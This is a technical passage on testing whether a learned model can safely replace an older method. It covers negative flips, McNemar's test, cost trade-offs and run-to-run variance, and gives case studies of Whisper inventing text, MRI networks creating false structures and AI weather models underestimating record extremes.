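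Recent language models also lose cases, meaning that a newer version gets wrong some that the older one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, a job that people used to do. The study kept the instructions fixed, replaced each model with later versions, and compared the grades with those of human judges. With a prompt that asked for the grade directly, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 raised exact agreement with the judges from 23 to 36 percent on one set of queries and from 24 to 41 percent on another, but the newer version still lost 6.7 percent of cases.

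The reported losses must be percentages of all the query-passage pairs, although the wording suggests percentages of the grades that Llama 3 had right. In the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, agreement fell by at least 20 points, so at least 20 percent of all pairs must have been negative flips. The reported loss is 28.0 percent. GPT-4o Mini graded 56 to 60 percent of the pairs correctly, and 28 percent of those would be only about 16 percent of all pairs. Llama 3.1 therefore lost about 29 percent of Llama 3's correct grades, and GPT-5 Mini lost around half of GPT-4o Mini's.

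The prompt mattered as much as the model. Yu and colleagues also tested a prompt that has the model answer a list of questions about each passage, then derives the grade from the answers. With that prompt, the same GPT update lost only 11.5 percent, and agreement went up. Some updates lose little even under the direct prompt, as when moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost 2.3 percent. An operator therefore has to test the model with its own prompt and settings, and can't rely on a flip rate from someone else's set-up.

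An operator who has only two published scores can still make a rough estimate of how often one method is right where the other is wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models' results is about accuracy × error rate. When two scores are close, that variance nearly equals the share of questions that one model gets right and the other wrong. Two models that each score 80 percent would then differ on about 16 percent of the questions, with each model alone correct on about 8 percent. Some of those differences are noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time.

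### Could the difference be chance?

The plant's model scored three points higher, but another 10,000 alarms might have given a different result. The alarms on which both methods were right, or both wrong, do not show which is more accurate. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 700 alarms on which only one method was right.

Suppose the two methods were in truth equally accurate. Each of the 700 changed alarms would then be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The engineers would expect about 350 losses, with a standard deviation of √700 / 2, or 13. They found 200, which is more than 11 standard deviations below 350. The usual form of the test statistic is

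(positive flips − negative flips)² / (positive flips + negative flips) = 300² / 700 = 128.6.

If the two methods were equally accurate, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so chance is not a believable explanation here. With 100 alarms and the same proportions, there would be 2 losses and 5 gains. Seven tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 45 percent of the time, so the engineers would have learned almost nothing from that result.

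Using the same alarms for both methods makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the three-point lead is 0.26 points. It would have been 0.39 if the engineers had tested the rules on one set of 10,000 alarms and the model on another, and they would have needed about 22,000 alarms for each method to bring it down to 0.26. Wang gives a similar example for a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant, or by 8 points if the analysis takes into account that both models attempted the same problems.

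McNemar's test only compares the overall accuracy of the two methods. If there had been 350 losses and 350 gains, the statistic would be 0 and the test would find no difference, even though the model would have mishandled 350 alarms that the rules handled correctly. The test would find no difference between the twin networks for the same reason. An operator who has set a limit on lost cases needs a range for the flip rate. At the plant, 200 losses among 9,000 old successes give a 95 percent range of roughly 1.9 to 2.5 percent. That range is below a limit of 3 percent and above a limit of 1.5 percent, but it is too wide to show whether the model meets a limit of 2.3 percent.

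All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, and alarms often aren't. One failing pump may set off 50 alarms within a minute, and a model that gets one of them wrong will probably get the rest wrong too. If the 200 losses came from a dozen incidents, the engineers have much less evidence than 200 independent losses would provide, and they should treat each incident as one case. Splitting the data by type also makes false findings more likely. If the plant tests 40 types of alarm separately at the usual 5 percent level, about two will look different by chance even if nothing has changed.

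### Weighing new errors against corrected ones

The model corrects 500 of the rules' errors and makes 200 new ones. If every error costs the same, the plant gains. It breaks even when

200 × cost of a new error = 500 × cost of an old error,

which happens when one new error costs as much as 2.5 old ones. Given the size of the sample, the true break-even ratio could lie anywhere from about 2.1 to 2.9. So a plant that puts the cost of a new error at 1.2 old ones can go ahead, and one that puts it at 5 should keep the rules. Only the plants in between need to argue about the exact cost.

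A new error can do more harm than an old one because nobody expects it, as with the clinic's invented prescriptions. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game where paid online workers labeled objects as defective or not with help from an AI assistant called Marvin. Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so accepting every suggestion earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

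Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers earned more when the better version made no new errors, but when it made errors in new places, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn where it failed. The game was artificial, with much simpler error patterns than a real model's and a deliberately high penalty. Performance also settled down again after a while. Still, the experiment shows that a more accurate replacement can leave a team worse off for a time, which supports giving new errors extra weight in the early months.

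The break-even figure of 2.5 also treats all the errors on each side as alike. In a plant there are really two kinds. A false call sends someone out to inspect equipment that is fine, while a missed fault leaves a real problem unattended. Suppose the engineers sort the changed alarms by kind:

| | Model's new errors | Rules' errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **False calls** | 180 | 490 |
| **Missed faults** | 20 | 10 |

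With the model, the plant would save 310 needless inspections but miss 10 more faults. The model is therefore the worse choice if a missed fault costs more than 31 inspections, and most plants would probably put the cost far higher. This is true even though the model is three points more accurate and the difference is highly significant by McNemar's test.

### When the test finds no severe error

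Some errors are too serious to trade against anything. Suppose the plant's greatest fear is that the model will dismiss an alarm from a real gas leak that the rules would have passed on, and that the test contained no such case. As in the clinic's search for invented drugs, a clean test does not prove a rate of zero, but it does set an upper limit. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives almost exactly

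r = 3 / n.

If n cases contain no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 alarms, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If the plant has 100,000 alarms a year, a clean test is still compatible with as many as 30 dismissed leaks a year.

The same formula gives the number of cases an operator needs to test. To show that severe errors happen less than once in 100,000 cases, the operator needs 300,000 cases without a severe error. If one occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the operator needs about 470,000 cases in total, with no further severe error. Few operators have that many labelled cases.

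The engineers can do much better by testing only cases in which the error could happen. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 alarms came from real leaks. If the model dismissed none of them, the test limits the share of leaks it would dismiss to 3/40, or 7.5 percent, which is poor protection. If the engineers gather 3,000 leak alarms from old records and sister plants, and the model dismisses none of those, the limit drops to 0.1 percent. Since leaks cause 4 in every 1,000 alarms, that is at most 4 dismissed leaks per million alarms. The engineers would need 750,000 ordinary alarms to establish the same limit. The gathered leaks must resemble the ones the plant will have.

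### When the same input gives different answers

The plant's rules return the same answer every time they run on the same alarm. A language model often doesn't, because the program that runs it usually picks each word at random from the likely ones. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three models each marked the same examination answers five times. The most consistent model gave identical marks in all five runs on only 49.8 percent of the items, and the least consistent on 36.4 percent. The most accurate model was not the most consistent.

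Random variation between runs can change which cases a model gets right, even when the model has not been updated. Suppose a model judges each alarm in a certain group correctly 80 percent of the time, at random. If engineers run it on Monday and again on Tuesday, about 16 percent of those alarms (0.8 × 0.2) will go from right to wrong, and another 16 percent will go from wrong to right. Anyone who thought the two runs came from different versions of the model would mistake the new errors for a serious regression.

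The remedy is to run each case several times and record the share of runs that came out right. At the plant, only the new method varies, so the expected negative flip rate can be found by adding up the model's share of wrong runs for each alarm the rules got right, then dividing by 10,000. If both methods vary, this calculation would show flips even between a model and itself, so it is better to compare the two methods' shares for each case and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

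*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares language models question by question, using a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. Cacioli put 2,000 exam questions to two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, ten times each. He divided the change in each question's share of right answers by an estimate of the measurement error, and called the change reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but accuracy reliably rose on 306 questions and reliably fell on 254.

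He also compared his results for Llama with the usual single run, in which the program always takes the likeliest word. The single run missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. It also flagged 329 questions as changed, and 83 of those, or 25 percent, showed no reliable change over the repeated runs. (The paper's abstract describes this as 25 percent of the unchanged questions, but the true share of those is about 5 percent.)

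The general point holds, but the numbers need to be read with care. Cacioli used one estimate of measurement error for all questions, and it is too small for those a model gets right about half the time. For Llama, a change of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable, but if both versions had an even chance of getting a question right, luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. When he shuffled the version labels as a check, Llama's losses were more than chance could produce, but Qwen's 254 were not. The totals for Llama are also inconsistent, since one part of the paper implies 426 changed questions and another implies 591.

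There is also some doubt about whether the single run's 83 extra flags are false. If an operator always has the model pick the likeliest word, its answers are normally fixed, and a flip in that mode is a real loss on that exact input. But the fixed answer may be so close to a toss-up that a slight rewording would reverse it. Wang calls such settings brittle for the related reason that they keep answers steady only for exactly the same model.

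Cacioli recommends running each question at least three times. Three runs make the totals steadier but are too few to show whether a model is reliable on a single case, since a model that answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of getting it right in all three runs. Wang separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from variation in the model's answers, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of test cases, and only adding more cases reduces it. When Wang compared models in pairs, prediction noise was larger than data noise on most of the benchmarks he measured. On the 164 programming problems, averaging over runs cut the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

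Yu and colleagues repeated part of their test three times, and agreement with the human judges moved by less than 0.1 points. This is good evidence that their averages are reliable. But individual grades can change in both directions and cancel out in the average, so we can't tell from this check how many of the individual flips would recur in another run.

One way to avoid this problem is to look for losses in groups of similar cases. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, takes up an earlier argument that a single failed case is too fine a unit for such systems and the overall score is too coarse. A group of related cases averages out much of the noise and can still show where the losses are. In Cacioli's data, for example, Llama 3.1 improved on economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 improved on economics, psychology and physics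 but got worse at law.

### When the labels are wrong

The table depends on the labels, and people sometimes label cases wrongly. When there are only two possible answers, as at the plant, a wrong label has one of two effects. If the methods gave the same answer, it moves the alarm between "both right" and "both wrong". If they gave different answers, it turns a negative flip into a positive one or the reverse.

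Wrong labels are likely to be most common among the changed alarms, since a case on which the rules and the model disagree may well have been hard for the inspector too. Suppose 20 percent of the labels on the 700 changed alarms are wrong, at random. The 200 apparent losses would then be made up of 80 percent of the true losses and 20 percent of the true gains, which implies 100 true losses and 600 true gains. The real flip rate would be 1.0 percent, and the break-even ratio would rise from 2.5 to 6.

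Systematic errors in the labels distort the comparison more than random ones. If the labels come from past records, and staff mostly accepted what the rules decided, then the records list many of the rules' mistakes as correct answers. Each time the model corrects one of those mistakes, it is counted as a negative flip. If engineers instead save time by having a similar learned model write the labels, the comparison favors the new model, because errors the two models share count as successes.

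Automatic grading can produce false flips as well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* leaves out answers that ran into the length limit, because a grader would mark them wrong for being cut off. Yu and colleagues had an AI model sort the Gemini Flash family's negative flips by cause, and it attributed 4.6 percent of those under the direct prompt to badly formatted answers. Whether to count such cases depends on how the model will be used. If the live system has the same length limit, or if another program must read the score, the operator gets no usable answer, even if the model would otherwise have been right.

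A negative flip can occur only where the two methods give different answers, so the engineers can have someone check the labels on just the 700 changed alarms and skip the other 9,300. Benkert and colleagues use the same fact to look for likely flips in unlabelled data. The reviewers should not know which method gave which answer, or they may favour the method they are used to. Where more than two answers are possible, both methods can be wrong in different ways, so the review has to cover every case where the answers differ. Wrong labels among the alarms where the methods agree will still distort the two accuracy scores, but they can't create or hide a flip.

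## Finding kinds of error the old method never made

A comparison on past cases can reveal an error only if one of those cases triggers it and the scoring picks it up. Both the cases and the scoring tend to reflect the old method. Organisations keep the cases that caused trouble, which are the ones the old method handled badly. The clinic's collection would be full of mumbled drug names and strong accents, because the typists struggled with them. It would probably not include a recording of an empty room where a doctor had left the machine running, because a typist would have thrown it away.

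A new kind of error may also be too rare to appear in the test, or it may look like good output, as the clinic's invented sentences do. Researchers have studied such errors in speech recognition, medical imaging and weather forecasting.

### Speech recognition that invents sentences

Older speech recognisers combined a model of sounds with a separate model of which words tend to follow each other. Their typical error is a misheard word, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which a reader can usually correct. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, uses a single network for the whole task. It was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). It writes a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the sound and the text so far. When the sound carries little information, Whisper can continue the transcript from the text alone.

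Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper makes up text. They used nearly 40 hours of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence, each with a human transcript, and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. The text that Whisper makes up often changes from one run to the next, while its correct text stays much the same. So a program picked out segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human one, and people checked those segments.

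In one segment the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter" and then, in the April run, added text about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. In the May run it added a different recipe.

The check confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. The two runs together produced 312 such transcripts, 1.2 percent of the 26,280. Thirty-eight percent of the 312 contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or a link to a website that nobody had mentioned.

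The usual score for speech recognition barely registers such errors. It is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

The segments averaged about 14 spoken words. If 1.2 percent of transcripts each gained ten invented words, the word error rate over the whole collection would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. A recogniser could offset that by getting slightly fewer words wrong elsewhere. The word error rate is also undefined for a recording with no speech, because it divides by the number of words spoken, so a test scored this way has to leave such recordings out.

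Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The result shows that a customer who switched from one of these products to Whisper would have encountered a new kind of error. But because they had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, the result can't rule out that the other products invent text on other recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested more recent recognisers on recordings of noise, for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2 percent of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3 percent.

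In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments, down from about 156 in each earlier run. That improvement is far too large to be luck, but it is weaker evidence about other recordings, because an update can remove old inventions and introduce new ones. A random sample of 250 segments contained one invention that neither earlier run had produced. One case in 250 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, so the sample is too small to show whether new inventions had become rare.

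Later studies have measured the fault directly by giving Whisper audio that contains no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) tested how the type and length of a sound affect Whisper's output, and collected the phrases it most often invents so that a program can look for them. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of Barański and colleagues' inputs. The rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88 percent for the same model on another collection of non-speech sounds. They reduced this to 27.33 percent by adjusting the network's internal values,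 which slightly increased errors on real speech.

A fault in Whisper can also spread to models trained on its transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper this way. These smaller models don't necessarily inherit the fault in full. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

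*Calm-Whisper* also suggests that reviewers can usually recognise text that Whisper invents within real speech. The transcripts in *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) give some reason to doubt this. Four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained a sentence that nobody had spoken. In one, about the death of the speaker's mother, Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much," which a reader might question. In another, a speaker said she was still groggy and Whisper added that she was very tired, which a reader would have no reason to question.

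### Scans that lose or gain structures

An MRI scanner records a set of measurements, and a computer calculates the image from them. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but then many different images fit the same data. An older approach, compressed sensing, picks an image that fits the data and has a simple mathematical description. It often comes with a proof that a small change in the measurements can change the image only slightly. With too few measurements, its images tend to look blurred or noisy, and a radiologist can see that they are poor. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans what images usually look like.

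Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for errors that the old approach did not make. They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, another kind of scan. Write x for the true image, A for the scanner's measuring process and f for the network, so that the measurements are Ax and the reconstructed image is f(Ax). A search algorithm looked for a disturbance r for which

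‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖ is large while ‖r‖ is small.

The algorithm searched for a barely visible change in the patient's image that altered the reconstruction as much as possible. For the network Deep MRI, the strongest disturbance the researchers used distorted the picture so badly that a doctor would reject it. The weakest was invisible but produced false features that a doctor might well accept as real, which makes it more dangerous. With another network, AUTOMAP, tiny disturbances in the measurements gradually erased a small heart shape that the researchers had drawn on a brain scan. The result looked like ordinary scanner noise, with no sign that a detail was missing.

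The researchers also added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images, as stand-ins for small details such as a tumour. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them. DAGAN, an MRI network, blurred them badly. Deep MRI reproduced them well, though its training images contained no such symbols. A network can therefore preserve detail well even if tiny disturbances easily upset it, and an operator who ran only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong network.

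With the old methods, more measurements give a better image. Three of the networks gave worse images when they received more measurements than in training, and a fourth stopped improving. Some scanners let staff change the number of measurements for each scan, so a technician who chose a longer scan to see a doubtful spot more clearly could get a worse image.

These tests show what can happen but not how often. The algorithm searched for the worst disturbance, and ordinary noise or slight patient movement may rarely produce anything close to it. Antun and colleagues accept that large statistical tests might show such false features to be uncommon. They also ran each test on an older method, which rules out the possibility that the scan was too poor to reconstruct. But the algorithm tailored the disturbances to the networks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the older methods would work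 with disturbances tailored to them.

False structures have also appeared without any deliberate disturbance. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public contest to reconstruct brain scans from reduced data, one entry added a blood vessel that did not exist, and another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Muckley and colleagues (2021), who reported the results, warned that such features are especially troublesome when they resemble normal anatomy.

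### Weather beyond anything in the records

A physics-based weather model calculates future weather from equations of motion and heat. It can put a storm in the wrong place or make a hot day too hot or too cool, but its equations don't prevent it from forecasting temperatures above the highest on record. A learned model is trained on decades of past weather, and since about 2022 such models have been more accurate than the best physics-based models on many measures of average performance.

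In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues checked whether this advantage holds for unprecedented weather. They compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid square in each calendar month. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

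The full test has about 179 million grid readings for the year, and fewer than one in 1,000 are heat records. If a model's squared error were four times its usual size on every heat record, its average squared error over all readings would rise by less than 0.3 percent. Over all readings, every learned model beat HRES for wind and all but Pangu-Weather beat it for temperature, but on the records alone HRES was better at almost every forecast range. The learned models underestimated how hot, cold or windy the record-breaking weather was, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which it broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

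Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was unfair. Developers often train single-forecast models to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. The best forecast is then 39, so even a model that had these probabilities exactly right would not predict a record. HRES runs a physical simulation once, and that run may reach 42. Averaging could also produce errors that grow with the margin by which the record is broken, so that pattern alone can't show that the models fail to extrapolate.

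Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are systems that issue many possible forecasts at once. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. When temperatures broke a heat record, they exceeded every forecast in the physics ensemble 39 to 45 percent of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction brought the physics ensemble down to 9 to 16 percent, but it still did worse than both learned ensembles on a fuller score of the forecast probabilities. On this evidence, a weather service that replaced the uncorrected physics ensemble with either learned one would have missed fewer heat records.

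The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. The European Centre produces two standard reconstructions of past weather. For 2022 they contain 795,818 and 622,799 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against the second reconstruction, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and the physics ensemble predicted records better in forecasts for midnight Greenwich time. The learned models did better again when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

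Averaging can't explain the results of an earlier experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained the weather model FourCastNet on its full data and again after removing every period with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger. Both versions had the same training goal, so averaging should have weakened their storms equally. On 20 Category 5 cyclones, the full version forecast the central pressure fairly well, though its storms were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms barely forecast anything stronger than the strongest tropical storms in its training data. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than those, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The two versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather as a whole. A third version,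 trained on just as little data but with the strong storms left in, did nearly as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the second version's errors.

FourCastNet is an early model, but the latest ones still underestimate strong winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN and GenCast, the two learned ensembles that did well on record heat, on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast did so for 78 percent. Both underestimated the peak wind at short and medium range, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference. A forecaster who switched would have a better idea of where to evacuate people, but might underestimate how strong the shelters need to be.

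So nobody can say in general whether learned models are worse at extremes. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* quotes Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, calling their result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The warning applies to an operator who wanted to replace HRES with one of the single-forecast models, whichever explanation is right, because the forecasts on record days would have been worse. An operator choosing among the newer ensembles needs separate evidence for heat and for wind.

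### Where such errors come from

In the speech and scan cases, the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the output, so the model fills the gap with something typical of its training data. Whisper often ends a transcript with "Thank you for watching!" or a subtitle credit, presumably because its training data included video subtitles. Such filler is most likely where the signal is weak and a person would leave a blank. The errors are hard to catch because training rewards output that resembles real text or real anatomy.

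The cyclone experiment shows a model failing to extrapolate to conditions outside the range of its training examples. A network fitted to moderate storms may reproduce them well without having learned the physical law that also holds for severe ones. In real cyclones, the wind at a given distance from the centre balances the pressure and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even in the version that had trained on strong storms.

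A model doesn't always fail outside the range of its training data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model still forecast some of that basin's strongest storms, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics had equally low pressures but did not help the model, because they work differently. So an operator can't judge the risk just by checking whether each input value lies within its past range.

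Shortcut learning can produce errors even on cases that look ordinary. A model that relies on a spurious signal, like the sunny sky in the tank pictures, fails when that signal is absent or misleading. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. One plausible reason is that the models rely on features peculiar to the original scanners. A radiologist who moves to another hospital does not start mistaking such features for signs of disease. Explanations of a model's outputs sometimes expose a shortcut but can also miss it.

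Developers often can't tell from the test score which of these faults a model has, because many different models can fit the same training data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The classifiers scored nearly the same on the usual test photographs, but their scores diverged much more on photographs with altered contrast or coarse pixels. Scores also diverged among models for detecting eye disease when they were tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

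Underspecification means one model's clean record is weak evidence about its successor, even if the developers use the same code and data. Antun and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about scanners. A hospital would have to test a separate network for every setting, because each may fail in its own way.

### Listing what the old method could not get wrong

An operator can begin the search without running anything, by asking which errors the old method ruled out or made very unlikely because of how it worked. Nobody will have built a check for those errors. The operator can ask people who know the old method well and people who use its results, such as the typists and the pharmacist at the clinic.

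| Old method | Error it ruled out or made very unlikely | What to try on the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Typists | Writing a sentence during a silence | Recordings without speech |
| Compressed sensing | A very different image after a tiny change in the data | The same scan with slight disturbances |
| Compressed sensing | A worse image from more data | The same scan with more measurements |
| Physical weather model | Storms that never exceed past strengths | Storms stronger than any in the training data |
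| Written alarm rules | Different answers to the same alarm | The same alarm several times |

It helps to ask which cases the old method rejected, what information it had that the new model lacks, and what laws or limits its output always satisfied. A clerk returns an unreadable form, for example, while a model may return a number for it. A judge knows how serious the present crime is, but COMPAS doesn't use that information.

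Making such a list takes little more than staff time, and staff can use it to focus the rest of the search on severe errors. But people list only the errors they can imagine. Someone at the clinic might think of invented sentences, but probably not of a web address at the end of a patient's letter. A list based on the old method's strengths also tends to leave out errors that both methods make.

### Behavioural tests and stress tests

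A behavioural test checks whether the model's output has a property it should have. Often the tester can choose an input for which the right behaviour is obvious, so nobody has to label anything. For example, a recording of rustling paper should give an empty transcript. A shape drawn on a scan should still appear in the reconstruction, and more measurements should not make the image worse.

A stress test uses harder conditions than usual, such as more noise, different equipment or more extreme values. Zhang and colleagues built one from existing data by selecting the record-breaking readings. The drone race described by the National Academies was another. A learned controller beat a human champion by half a second, but the human pilots won easily after a small change to the course.

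Such tests can find errors that would almost never appear in a random sample, and they can measure how often the errors occur under the test conditions. To estimate how often an error will occur in use, the operator also needs to know how common those conditions are:

errors in use = share of cases with the condition × error rate under the condition.

If one clinic recording in 200 contains no speech, and the model writes text for 40 percent of those, one recording in 500 will have a wholly invented transcript. At the 87 percent rate that Aparin and colleagues measured, it would be about one in 230. The clinic should therefore test the model with sounds from its own rooms.

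Some of these tests take much more work than others. Playing 1,000 silent recordings to a speech recogniser might take an afternoon, and a program can count the results. Chalumeau and colleagues needed more than 6,000 hours on advanced graphics processors for part of their cyclone test. Sun and colleagues had to train 25 models, which an operator who buys a finished model can't do. If the operator can't retrain the model, the best substitute is to test it on the most extreme real cases that occurred after the training data ended.

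Passing a test shows only how a model behaves under the conditions the testers created. Developers who know the test may also fix the model for those inputs alone. *Calm-Whisper* reports over 80 percent fewer inventions on non-speech sounds, but that figure does not show how the repaired model handles a long pause in the middle of a sentence. It is safer to withhold some tests from the developers and to test the repaired model under similar conditions too.

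The choice of reference can also change the test result. Chalumeau and colleagues note that one of the weather reconstructions used for training and testing makes cyclone winds too weak. A model that copied the reconstruction perfectly would pass the test and still underestimate those winds. If possible, the operator should check a sample against direct measurements, as Wessel and colleagues did with weather stations.

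### Looking for groups where errors cluster

The errors found so far may be concentrated in a group that nobody thought to list. To search for such groups, the operator first makes a table of the tested cases, with each case's result and whatever else the operator knows about it, such as the recording's length, the ward, the equipment or the patient's age. A program then looks for combinations of features with unusually high error rates. For images and text, the program can also group cases that a neural network represents internally with similar numbers, but a person then has to work out what the cases in each group have in common.

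Koenecke and colleagues suspected from the start that Whisper would do worse with speakers who have aphasia. It added made-up text to 1.7 percent of their audio segments and 1.2 percent of the control group's. Among 6,046 segments from speakers matched for age, education and similar traits, the rates were 1.8 and 1.1 percent. People with aphasia pause more, and silence or faint sound made up 41 percent of their recordings, compared with 15 percent for the control group.

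A statistical model of the inventions links them to the amount of speech as well as to silence. With other features held equal, raising the silent share from 15 to 41 percent multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.3, while adding ten words to the transcript's true text multiplies them by about 1.75. The clinic should therefore examine long recordings as well as those with long pauses.

This kind of search needs a lot of labelled errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1.2 and 1.7 percent, the clinic would need about 9,000 recordings in each group. It would also find false patterns if it tried many features, so it has to confirm any suspicious group on new cases. The search will miss errors that are unrelated to any recorded feature. The researchers who tested Whisper on Swiss German could find no pattern in when it invented sentences.

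The new model can also do badly on a group because the group's cases are hard for any method, so the operator should compare both methods' error rates within the group. Wessel and colleagues did this by region and found that WeatherGen's lead over the physics ensemble on heat records, large on average, was only 1 or 2 percent in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

### Having experts judge the disagreements

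Most operators have far more unlabelled cases than labelled ones. They can run both methods on the unlabelled cases and have an expert review those where the answers differ. This finds errors that nobody has listed, because the reviewer doesn't need to know what to look for. It also brings in recent and odd cases that never made it into a test collection. Programs can also search automatically for systematic differences between two models. An operator can later repeat the review on live cases while the old method still makes the decisions.

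At the chemical plant, the rules and the model gave different answers on 7 percent of alarms. If the engineers ran 100,000 unlabelled alarms through both, they would get about 7,000 disagreements, and judging them all at three minutes each would take 350 hours. They could judge a random 500 in 25 hours, but if a new kind of error accounted for only 7 of the 7,000, the sample would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one. The engineers would do better to combine a random sample with a targeted one, made up of cases where a mistake would be severe or the two answers are far apart.

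With free text, almost every pair of answers differs in some way, so the clinic would need a filter, which could select transcripts in which the model wrote several words in a row that the typist did not. Koenecke and colleagues used much the same method when they compared Whisper's runs with each other and with the human transcript. Their filter would miss any invented text that was the same in both runs, which is why they regard their count as too low. The clinic's filter would miss a single invented drug name, or a dropped "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

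The experts need the original recording or measurements as well as the two answers. If they see only the transcripts, they might prefer the smooth sentence to the gap. They also need to be able to answer "can't tell". If an expert can't make out the mumbled words, the typist was right to leave a gap, and a confident sentence is an error even if it happens to be correct.

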